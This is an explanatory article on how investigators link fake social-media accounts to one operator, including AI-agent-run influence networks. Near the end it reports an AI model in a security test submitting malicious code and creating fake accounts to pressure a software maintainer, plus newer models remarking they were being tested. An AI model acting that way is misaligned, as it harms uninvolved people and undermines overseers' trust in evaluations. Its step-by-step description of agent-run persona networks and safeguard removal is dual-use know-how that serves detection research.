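# How investigators link fake accounts to one operator, and what changes when AI agents run them

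## What it means to attribute a network of fake accounts

An inauthentic account network is a set of online accounts under common control that pose as unconnected people or organisations. Each invented identity, such as a nurse with strong views on foreign policy or a local news brand, is called a persona and may use one or more accounts. The operator is the person or team that controls the accounts, directly or through software. The sponsor is whoever commissions or pays the operator, and is often a different party. Attribution means showing that accounts share an operator, then identifying the operator or the sponsor.

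States, political parties and public relations firms run these networks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on them publicly since 2017. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the networks it has removed came from 81 countries, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Counts like these partly reflect where investigators look. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) found a similar Russian lead in published research and thought that investigators' priorities and familiarity with Russian methods had heavily skewed it.

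Many cases have depended on operator mistakes, meaning unintended acts by the people behind a network that reveal common control or identity. For example, someone gives two personas the same photograph or posts from the wrong account. These mistakes are important evidence because of what an investigator has to prove.

### Deception, not content

The central rule against networks of fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram is *Inauthentic Behavior*, a policy that Meta's investigators enforce. It covers deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals" (accounts, Pages, Groups and the like). Meta reserves the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for more sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The policy concerns who is behind the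 accounts, not whether their posts are true, and Meta applies it "agnostic of content or ideology".

So a network can break the rule without posting anything false. One that Meta removed in 2026 promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. A thousand people who repeat a false rumour under their own names do not break this rule, though they may break others. The investigator has to show control and concealment, and fact-checking the posts does not help much with either.

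Meta has also reduced what it needs to prove. An earlier version of the policy required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and the current one does not. An earlier definition of foreign interference required that a network act "on behalf of a foreign or government actor", while the current one requires only that the operators be in a different country from their audience. The newer test is easier to meet because investigators can often work out where operators are without learning who they work for.

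### Three questions that need different evidence

Attributing a network of fake accounts involves asking whether the accounts share an operator, who that operator is, and who is paying. Evidence that settles one of these questions may help little with the others, but public discussion tends to treat them as one.

An investigator can compare accounts with one another and show that they share an operator without learning the operator's name. But accounts made by the same supplier can look as if one operator runs them all. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that the makers were probably storing them for later use. If two unrelated customers bought accounts from a stock like that, the accounts would share only their place and method of creation.

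To name the operator, investigators need evidence that links the network to a person or organisation outside it. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) describes an example from computer espionage. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to the name Chen Ping. Hartley then found an online photo album with a folder called "office", and the military hats, equipment and buildings in the pictures led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, but they report that two other security firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into personas.

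The sponsor is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because doing so takes records of payments, contracts or orders, and the arrangements can be complicated. In its 2026 report, Meta describes a network in France and Spain with links to foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russian individuals trying to hide the network's origin. It describes another, in Israel, that it believes was a commercial service with several clients. Two Russian campaigns outsourced work to the same contractor. An investigator who found evidence only of that contractor could easily mistake the two campaigns for one, or attribute one client's campaign to the other.

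Investigators can show that fake accounts belong to one network without being able to show who runs it. In July 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts because it could show that they were connected and deceptive, but it declined to say who was behind them. Stamos (2018), then the company's chief security officer, explained why in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* The obvious suspect was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that had run fake American accounts around the 2016 election. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, but real political groups had also interacted with IRA content in the past. Some of the network's methods matched the IRA's, but by then those methods were public knowledge and anyone could have copied them.

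A state can be involved in an operation to different degrees. Stamos borrowed a ten-step scale by Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, that runs from "state-prohibited", where a government tries to stop the activity, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are part of the state. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to influence campaigns and also ranks attributions by precision. The least precise identify only a country. More precise ones identify individuals associated with an organisation there, then an organisation acting for a government, and finally named people working for that organisation on the government's behalf. Phrases like "Kremlin-backed" leave both the degree of state involvement and the precision of the attribution unclear.

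### Who holds the evidence

Pamment and Smith sort the material into four classes and then ask who can see it. The table follows their matrix, somewhat condensed.

| Class | Outside researchers | Platforms | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: traces in digital systems | Domain ownership, some IP addresses, economic ties | Backend data on accounts | Intercepted signals; platform data under warrant |
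| Behavioural: how the accounts act | Posting, sharing and following patterns | The same, with private groups and hidden accounts | The same, with intercepts and human sources |
| Contextual: content, politics, who benefits | Narratives, language, political setting | The same, with records of past takedowns | The same, with classified assessments |
| Legal and ethical: whether to name anyone | Libel risk, research ethics, personal safety | Commercial interests, data protection | Diplomacy, protection of sources |

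The legal and ethical class governs whether anyone says publicly who was responsible, and in what words. It is not really evidence of who did it. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts the scheme without this class and also leaves out classified sources.

Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to gather and to misinterpret. Asking who benefits from a campaign is a sensible way to identify suspects, but several governments may want the same thing. The question can also mislead investigators in a false flag operation, in which someone plants evidence to make them blame another party. Stamos thought that a company should not publicly assess the political motives of states, because it lacks the intelligence information to do so.

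The platforms hold most of the stronger technical evidence. In First Draft's interview *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Stamos called it "almost uniquely available to the companies". Published research therefore often relies on attributions made by others. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports by 24 organisations and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to an outside attribution. Often a platform had told a favoured research team about a coming takedown, and the team had then looked for public examples that fitted. In such cases, agreement between the platform and the researchers amounts to roughly one finding, not two. Outsiders are now in a worse position because platforms restricted access to their data in 2024 and 2025, according to Smith and colleagues.

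Governments publish less than other investigators, even though they can see the most evidence when they choose to look. In the Mueller report, the US special counsel's account of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the section on influence operations was the most heavily redacted, with 46 per cent of it blacked out.

Model vendors, the companies that host language models and log each call under a customer account, don't have a column in the 2022 matrix, although their records would count as proprietary data. They can see an operator's work before anyone posts it, which the others mostly cannot. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, and describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A platform would see only the resulting posts. Vendors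 can see this work only if the operator uses a hosted model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private hardware, leaves no vendor log.

### Levels of confidence

Investigators never see all the evidence, so they state how confident they are in their conclusions. Microsoft uses the same confidence levels as the US intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, to justify high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious doubts about the sources.

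These definitions grade the evidence but put no number on the conclusion, so they are hard to compare. In a table comparing several scales, Smith and colleagues place Microsoft's "high" at 60 to 79 out of 100, a range that a common standard for exchanging threat data labels "medium" or "probably true". A reader who takes "high confidence" to mean near-certainty could be badly misled.

Confidence levels also apply to particular claims, and a single label for the whole case hides the differences between them. An investigator can reasonably be highly confident that forty accounts share an operator, moderately confident that the operator is a certain firm, and have only a guess about the client.

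### How much one signal is worth

Underneath the labels there is a more exact way to think about evidence, even if investigators rarely write it down. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if two accounts share an operator than if they do not:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the evidence if the accounts share an operator) ÷ (chance of seeing it if they do not)

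To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator starts with one fake account and a pool of 10,001 others, one of which has the same operator. The prior odds for any account in the pool are 1 to 10,000. A signal appears in half of all pairs with a common operator and in one in 2,000 unrelated pairs, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,000. A match on this signal raises the odds to only 1 to 10. About five of the 10,000 unrelated accounts will match by chance, while the account with the same operator has a 50% chance of matching, so an investigator who names a matching account on this signal alone will usually be wrong.

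A second, independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds of 1 to 10 by 1,000, giving 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent. This calculation requires the signals to be independent, and signals that look separate often have a common cause. The result also depends on the starting odds. In a pool of a million accounts, the same two signals would leave the odds about even, so a search of a whole platform needs much stronger evidence than a check on two accounts that a good tip has already singled out.

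The strength of a link between accounts depends mostly on the base rate, meaning how common the shared trait is among unrelated accounts. Smith and colleagues examined a Russian website, fondfbr.ru, whose IP address also hosted about 1,700 other sites. They treat the shared hosting as suggestive but grant that it appears in many innocent set-ups. It is very weak evidence of a link between any two of those sites, because cheap hosting often puts unrelated sites on the same address. Rid and Buchanan make the same point about malicious software. Some code modules are so widespread that finding them in two attacks is almost no evidence of a connection. But the malware programs Stuxnet and Duqu shared key modules that were not widely available, so researchers could be reasonably certain that the same people wrote both.

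Operator mistakes can have high likelihood ratios even when they are rare. Suppose a slip occurs in one in a hundred pairs of accounts with a common operator, but in only one in a million unrelated pairs. Its ratio is 10,000, so finding it outweighs many shared hashtags and opinions. Most networks will never contain that slip, and its absence is little evidence against a common operator, since the ratio for not seeing it is about 0.99.

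It also matters whether the operators meant to produce the evidence. They choose their slogans and posting style, and a rival can study and copy those choices, which worried Stamos in 2018. Evidence left unintentionally, such as the office photo album Hartley found, is harder to imitate by accident and less likely to be staged. But someone could plant a mistake on purpose, so an investigator still has to consider forgery.

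The figures above are invented for illustration. One can fairly object to putting numbers on this evidence, since few base rates have been measured in published work, and Rid and Buchanan warn that formal models of attribution can give a false air of precision. Still, doing the arithmetic requires an investigator to ask how often strangers would show the same trait, which assigning a confidence label alone does not.

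All of this assumes that a person is running the accounts and can make mistakes. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three targets of attribution in hacking cases: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Software may now be replacing the person at the keys. Meta found generative AI in every coordinated network described in its 2026 report, though it had not yet seen threat actors make extensive use of agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can plan and act over many steps. In an agent-run network, agents decide most of the posts and replies. There is still an operator, and perhaps a sponsor, but an operator who never logs in as a persona can't make the mistake of logging in to the wrong account. Investigators then have to find out what else connects the accounts.

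## How AI agents run a set of personas, and which networks have been caught

The software behind an agent-run network provides most of the links between its accounts. In a network run by people, many of the links come from the staff, because one person writes for several personas and sometimes mixes them up.

### Staff and software

In a staffed operation, people work in shifts and look after several accounts each. A manager gives them a task sheet with topics and talking points, checks what they post and reports to whoever is in charge. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to help manage staff while producing pro-Russian stories for a local radio station. The operator had Claude draft job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and employment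 contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also scored staff articles and asked Claude to recommend whom to fire.

An agent-run network hands the writing and posting to a language model. The operator then has to put into files and software what an employee would carry in their head. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software must tell it each time who it is pretending to be and what that persona has already said. One round of activity goes roughly like this:

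1. A scheduler, which is a program that starts jobs at set times, picks a persona.
2. The software collects the persona file (name, home town, opinions, manner of writing), the standing instructions for the campaign, and stored notes on what the persona has done before.
3. It sends all this to the model along with some recent posts by other users.
4. The model chooses an action, such as replying to one post and ignoring the others, and writes the reply.
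5. The software carries out the action through the persona's account, usually by way of a proxy, an intermediate server that hides where the traffic comes from.
6. It saves a note of the action for the next round.

The table compares the parts of a typical agent-run network with their equivalents in a staffed operation. Some networks leave out the memory or let the agent start its own tasks.

| Part | Staffed operation | Agent-run network | Who shares it |
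|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and choosing | Employee | Language model | Usually every persona |
| Identity | Profile sheet | Persona file | One persona |
| Campaign line | Task sheet | Standing instructions | Every persona in the campaign |
| Recollection | Employee's memory, notes | Memory files | One persona, sometimes all |
| Timing | Shifts | Scheduler | Every persona |
| Account access | Logins on staff devices | Logins stored for the software | One per account, in a common store |
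| Connection | Proxies | Proxies | Some personas or all |
| Supervision | Reports to a manager | Dashboard | Every persona |

The last column matters because of cross-persona leakage, in which material belonging to one persona or to the operator appears under another persona. The material has to pass through something that both of them use. In a staffed operation that is often an employee, who may mix up their own six accounts but is unlikely to post from a colleague's. In an agent-run network, standing instructions reach every persona, so a fault in one file can show up across all the accounts at once.

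A long instruction file written for one campaign is much better evidence of a shared operator than a common language model, which thousands of unrelated people may use. One operator, whose campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood included about 300 fake influencer accounts, kept a master file for an agent named "Deadshot", and the same mission statement appeared in hundreds of sessions. The file also listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

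In another case in the same report, several people running a campaign aimed at Iranians shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But they all used an agent platform called "Viktor", where each workspace had memory files of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace and connected the campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the movement's political front.

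Even a distinctive file can lead investigators to link unrelated networks. One operator in Anthropic's report was building a course to teach the workflow to others, and students who copy the instructions could end up with nearly identical files.

### Text, scripts and decisions

Operators can use AI heavily without running an agent network. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same template, word for word, to market retail brands. The operator had already decided on the messages and used Claude to produce tweets in volume and make them sound like ordinary people. Whoever posts AI-written tweets like these can still make the familiar mistakes that let investigators link accounts.

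The content can be more elaborate than tweets. Meta removed a Russian network built around a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Its invented analysts had AI-generated profile photos and appeared in AI-generated videos, and the operators placed papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas". The network had 24 accounts and Pages, with about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. Meta found it after OpenAI shared information. Meta does not describe any AI agent choosing what the analysts did.

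In scripted posting, a program also publishes the material, following fixed rules. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a script that called Claude for 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator had little to do once the system was running, but according to Anthropic's description, the system did not react to what viewers said.

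Operations that follow fixed rules tend to leave regular traces. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used a similar system to run about 70 fake local news sites, and promoted them with more than 250 fake commenters on X. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. All the sites also ran on a single web deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to one operator account.

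Agents, by contrast, choose what to do. Published reports don't always make clear whether a network used them. The Israeli commercial network in Meta's August 2026 report had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's programming interface to write comments that fitted the posts they appeared under, which boosted the network's main accounts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta does not say whether the software commented on posts from a fixed list, which would be scripted posting with AI-written text, or the model picked the posts, which would be closer to an agent-run network. Meta links the network to individuals in Israel but does not publish the evidence.

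### The influence-for-hire service that Claude steered

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of a model choosing the accounts' actions. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political alignment, for clients in several countries. For each post by a real user, Claude judged whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, according to the client's objectives. Claude also wrote the replies in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

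The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, and the operator doesn't seem to have wanted them to. The service aimed for long-term engagement and promoted moderate political views, which would make its accounts harder to notice than many accounts repeating the same angry slogan.

Anthropic found the operation in its records of Claude's use, with tools that sort and summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns of misuse. Such records are good evidence that accounts share an operator, because the instructions for personas on different platforms pass through the same customer's account. Neither X nor Facebook could have seen the whole network in its own data.

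Anthropic was much less certain about the sponsor. The narratives were consistent with what the company would expect from state-affiliated campaigns, but it had not confirmed a link to any state. It did not name the operator or the clients, so outsiders can't check whether the clients were governments, parties or companies.

### GoLaxy's documents

Investigators of GoLaxy, a Beijing company, started from the firm's own files instead of its accounts. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a large collection of PDFs in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of them that September.

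GoLaxy publicly describes itself as a firm that analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. In the documents, it claims that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can reshape opinion on the government's behalf by targeting individual users, according to a New York Times report collected in the AI Incident Database. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist, said in a Lawfare podcast that the system gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. They connect it to operations around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns* adds that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. These profiles would be useful for preparing a campaign aimed at those people, but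 they are not evidence that one took place.

Goldstein and Benson argued in an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already running AI-driven influence operations. The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of what the company was offering, but weaker evidence of how well the system worked, because a company that sells propaganda software has a strong reason to exaggerate. A platform also can't tell from a product description which accounts to remove. To find them, an investigator would have to match the documents to activity on the platform, for instance through account names or dated campaign plans.

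A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the company claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controlled it. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry of Chinese firms that sell censorship, surveillance and propaganda services and have become part of how the state governs. Many companies in such a market will have government customers, so GoLaxy's ties to the state make it a plausible contractor, but further evidence is needed to show that an official ordered a particular campaign.

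### The 2026 campaigns on open-weight models

The networks closest to the full agent-run design became public in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report, describes operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that built agents from Chinese open-weight models. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The campaigns were crude, but the officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing such work.

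*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller text of the article, reports that US intelligence, technology companies and security experts investigated the campaigns. They judged the Chinese and Iranian ones to be state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. The officials spoke anonymously and gave these conclusions without the evidence. With open-weight models, there may have been no vendor log to consult, so the most likely basis is platform data and intelligence sources, but this is a guess that readers outside those organisations cannot check. Little is public about the Chinese campaign beyond the judgement that the state was behind it.

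#### The Iranian accounts

Frenkel and colleagues describe an Iranian campaign in which agent-generated accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views to nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks before their report, Meta announced that it had removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts from Iran that used the same disguise, also tagged journalists and politicians, promoted the same politics and had about 79,400 followers. These are almost certainly the same network, or overlapping parts of it.

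US officials described AI agents, but Meta doesn't mention them in this case. It writes about operators who used fake accounts, managed meme pages and produced content, some of it with AI. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* says the tactics "aren't especially novel". The officials may have had evidence from outside the platform, since a platform sees what an account does but may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is doing it. They may also have used "agent" loosely, for a network that people ran with a lot of AI help. Nothing published so far settles this.

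Meta's figures make the network look less like a swarm, because nearly all its known audience on Meta's platforms followed a few dozen Instagram accounts. The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches worked. The spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

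Meta says an internal investigation found links between the accounts and people in Iran, but it does not explain how. All the traffic came through proxies or hosting services in the United States and Canada, so looking up the IP addresses would have pointed to North America, and Meta must have had other evidence. In its general discussion of AI-enabled networks, Meta says only that it found them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. It says these methods still work because operators find it difficult to hide such signals completely.

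#### IntelEye's accounts

IntelEye is the only operator in these campaigns to have given its own version of events. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that the United States has blacklisted, founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's national elections, due the following month, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

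The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different account (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 existing accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

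The disagreement over where the accounts came from matters to investigators. If the agents opened the accounts, the registration data would lead towards IntelEye's systems. If IntelEye bought them, the same data would lead to the seller, and possibly to the seller's other customers, who might have nothing to do with Israeli politics. Only activity after the sale would identify IntelEye. The platforms could probably resolve this from their records, but none has published an answer.

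IntelEye admits that it controlled the accounts, so the remaining dispute is about why it ran them. The accounts posted both for and against Netanyahu, which could fit an experiment, because a researcher testing detection might not care which side they took. It would also fit a contractor practising on a live election or showing a customer what it could do. Even if the accounts were run for research, real people argued with them in the weeks before a vote. An investigator could test the research explanation by looking for a research plan written before the accounts went live, and for any contract or payment from a client, but none of these is public.

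### How common agent-run networks are

These cases don't show that most operators have switched to agents. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American technology firm Two Six Technologies, studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of accounts stayed between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the volume of posts fell by half. The firm concluded that operators were reusing old accounts in new campaigns and were not widely using agents to create new ones. It suggested that operators may lack the skill to use agents this way, or that X may be well enough protected against them.

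Operators did appear to be using AI to improve quality. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

The study is the best evidence available on how common these practices are, since case reports cover only networks that somebody caught and chose to publicise. But it is less informative about agents than the headline result suggests, because it counts accounts, and an agent can run an old account as well as a new one. According to Sellek, IntelEye did this with the accounts it bought, and a study that looked for a rise in new accounts would not have detected it. Longer quiet periods don't settle whether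 an agent is running an account either, since they could mean that a person is asleep or that a scheduler has been set to imitate one.

Two Six Technologies excluded accounts that post about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, as well as throwaway accounts made for a single story. The study does not cover a network like the Iranian one, both because of its country and because its personas talked about American politics. The classifiers had an average precision of 86 per cent, so about one flagged account in seven was probably genuine. The company did not attribute the accounts to either government, because supporters may run some of them without orders.

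The study and Meta's remark that it hasn't seen threat actors use agents extensively suggest that in mid-2026 people still made most of the decisions in a typical influence network. Investigators had caught several agent-run networks, most of them small or clumsy, though they may have caught the clumsy ones first.

### Accounts that nobody ordered

In all the cases so far, somebody wanted the fake accounts to exist, but an agent that can open accounts for itself could create them without anyone wanting it to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

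The institute published its analysis in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

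If the maintainer had complained and a platform had investigated, it might have found accounts with a common origin all pushing one person to accept the same code, and traced them to a British government body. The investigators could have traced the accounts correctly and still drawn the obvious but false conclusion that the institute was trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. Healey's scale of state involvement has no good category for an attack that came out of the government's own test against its wishes.

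Linking accounts to one operator is therefore weaker evidence of intent when the operator uses agents. In a staffed network, somebody had to invent each persona and log in, so whoever controls the accounts usually meant to create them. With agents, an investigator also needs to know what the operator told the agent to do, and whether the operator noticed the accounts and left them running. Buying 10,000 accounts, as IntelEye says it did, is a deliberate act by people, whatever their purpose. In the institute's test, the fake accounts came from the model, and the organisation under suspicion and its model vendor held the instructions and records that would prove it.

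## Reused images, domains, tracking codes and login infrastructure

Before a persona can post, its operator needs an account, a way to register it (usually a phone number or email address), a picture, an internet connection and sometimes a website. These things take money or effort to get, so an operator with many personas tends to reuse some items. An investigator can link the accounts through whatever they share, provided few unrelated accounts share it too.

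| Shared identifier | Who can see it | Why unrelated accounts might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile picture or posted image | Anyone | Popular memes, stock photos |
| Creation date | Anyone, sometimes only to the month or year | A news event that draws in new users |
| Web domain and its hosting | Anyone, though owners can hide their names | Cheap hosting with thousands of customers |
| Analytics or advertising code | Anyone who reads the page's source code | A web agency with several clients |
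| Phone number or email address | Platform | A family or office account, a number that someone has resold |
| Login IP address | Platform | Mobile networks, offices, commercial proxies |
| Device | Platform | Shared computers |
| Posting software | Platform; on Twitter, once anyone | Popular scheduling tools |

Outsiders can see almost nothing in the lower half of the table, so they mostly work with pictures, dates and websites.

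### Pictures and batches of accounts

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, used several of these public traces in *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024). More than fifty accounts had been replying to politicians with accusations that Qatar was funding the protests. The operator had apparently created many of them in batches on the same day, and nearly all had faces that looked AI-generated. Two accounts posted the same text and the same picture seconds apart. The picture showed an elephant in a classroom, wearing a headband with meaningless Arabic lettering, a typical fault of image generators. These matching posts are stronger evidence of a single operator than the shared creation dates, because thousands of people join X every day but two strangers are very unlikely to post the same picture and text within seconds of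 each other.

At least twelve of the accounts had promoted a website that the Israeli marketing firm Stoic had used in an earlier campaign. But anyone can link to a public website, and DFRLab concluded only that this network and Stoic's might be connected.

Operators often crop or recolour an image before reusing it, so investigators also need to match pictures that are not identical. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, by Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), reduced each image to 384 numbers that describe how much of each shade of red, green and blue it contains. Slightly altered copies usually get the same numbers. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), researchers checked a sample of 618 image pairs by hand and found 106 exact copies and 36 altered ones, so a search for exact copies would have missed about a quarter of the matches.

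Pacheco and colleagues applied their method to tweets about the Hong Kong protests and found 315 accounts in three clusters that kept posting the same pictures. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. The method cannot distinguish a covert network from activists who share posters openly, and the researchers recommend inspecting every cluster by hand.

### From a table of accounts to a network

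The same general method works for images, links, apps or any other identifier:

1. Make a table with a row for each account and a column for each identifier, and enter how often the account used it.
2. Multiply each count by a weight that is larger for rarer identifiers. This is tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a technique from text search.
3. Compare every pair of rows and give the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.
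4. Keep only the pairs that score above a threshold, and draw a link between them.
5. Treat each set of accounts that these links join together, directly or through others, as a cluster to investigate.

In its usual form, the weight is

weight = ln(N ÷ n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the identifier. Among 100,000 accounts, an app that 90,000 of them use has a weight of ln(1.11), or about 0.1. An app that only 12 use has a weight of ln(8,333), or about 9.

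The usual score is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two rows together entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the rows' lengths (the square root of the sum of each row's squared entries). Suppose three accounts have each posted 100 times through these two apps:

| Account | Posts through common app | Posts through rare app | Weighted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 10.0, 45.1 |
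| B | 80 | 20 | 8.4, 180.6 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10.5, 0 |

On the raw counts, A has a similarity of 0.999 with C, which has never used the rare app, and 0.982 with B. After weighting, A's similarity is 0.985 with B and only 0.22 with C. With a threshold of 0.9, the method links A to B but not to C.

If account D also posts only through the common app, C and D get a perfect score of 1, although all they share is an app that nine in ten accounts use. Cosine similarity compares the proportions within two rows, so when each row has a single entry, the weight cancels out. Researchers therefore usually discard very common identifiers and accounts with too little activity before comparing accounts.

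Activity can mislead in the other direction too, because very active accounts end up sharing many of the same popular items just by sharing so much. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, corrected for this by simulating accounts that were just as active but picked items at random, in proportion to their popularity, and counting how often chance alone produced a similarity as high as the real one. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would have treated them alike. But chance produced a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

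This correction estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often unrelated accounts would look this similar. But it assumes that unrelated accounts choose what to share at random, whereas football fans, for example, share football links. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap they detect may reflect common interests. They tested eight versions of their method on nine operations and measured the chance that it would rank an account from the operation as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best version averaged about 0.75. It was nearly perfect on one Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the fake ones.

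### Posting software in state-linked networks

Twitter used to publish the name of the app that sent each tweet. Anyone who wrote a program to post automatically had to register it as an app, so even an operator's home-made tool had a publicly visible name. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses these names to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. The accounts had used 3,877 apps. After the study excluded apps with very few or more than 500 users, among other filters, 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and about 21 million tweets remained.

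Some of the links they found are convincing. Two groups of Internet Research Agency accounts, one of 139 and one of 58, posted through tools called "masss post5" and "masss post4". The groups had no accounts in common but spread the same hoaxes, including one about a disaster at a chemical plant. Pote and colleagues think the operator split them to reduce the risk of detection. Hardly anyone else would have a tool with that misspelt name, so the names still connect the groups.

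Attempts to look ordinary can have the same effect. Twitter required every app name to be unique, so an operator who wanted to pass off a tool as a well-known app had to alter the name slightly. Saeed and colleagues described misspellings and extra spaces in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024), and Pote and colleagues found a copy of Tweetbot for iOS with a Greek omicron in place of the "O". A casual reader would mistake such a name for the real one, but software can tell them apart, and almost nobody else uses the altered name.

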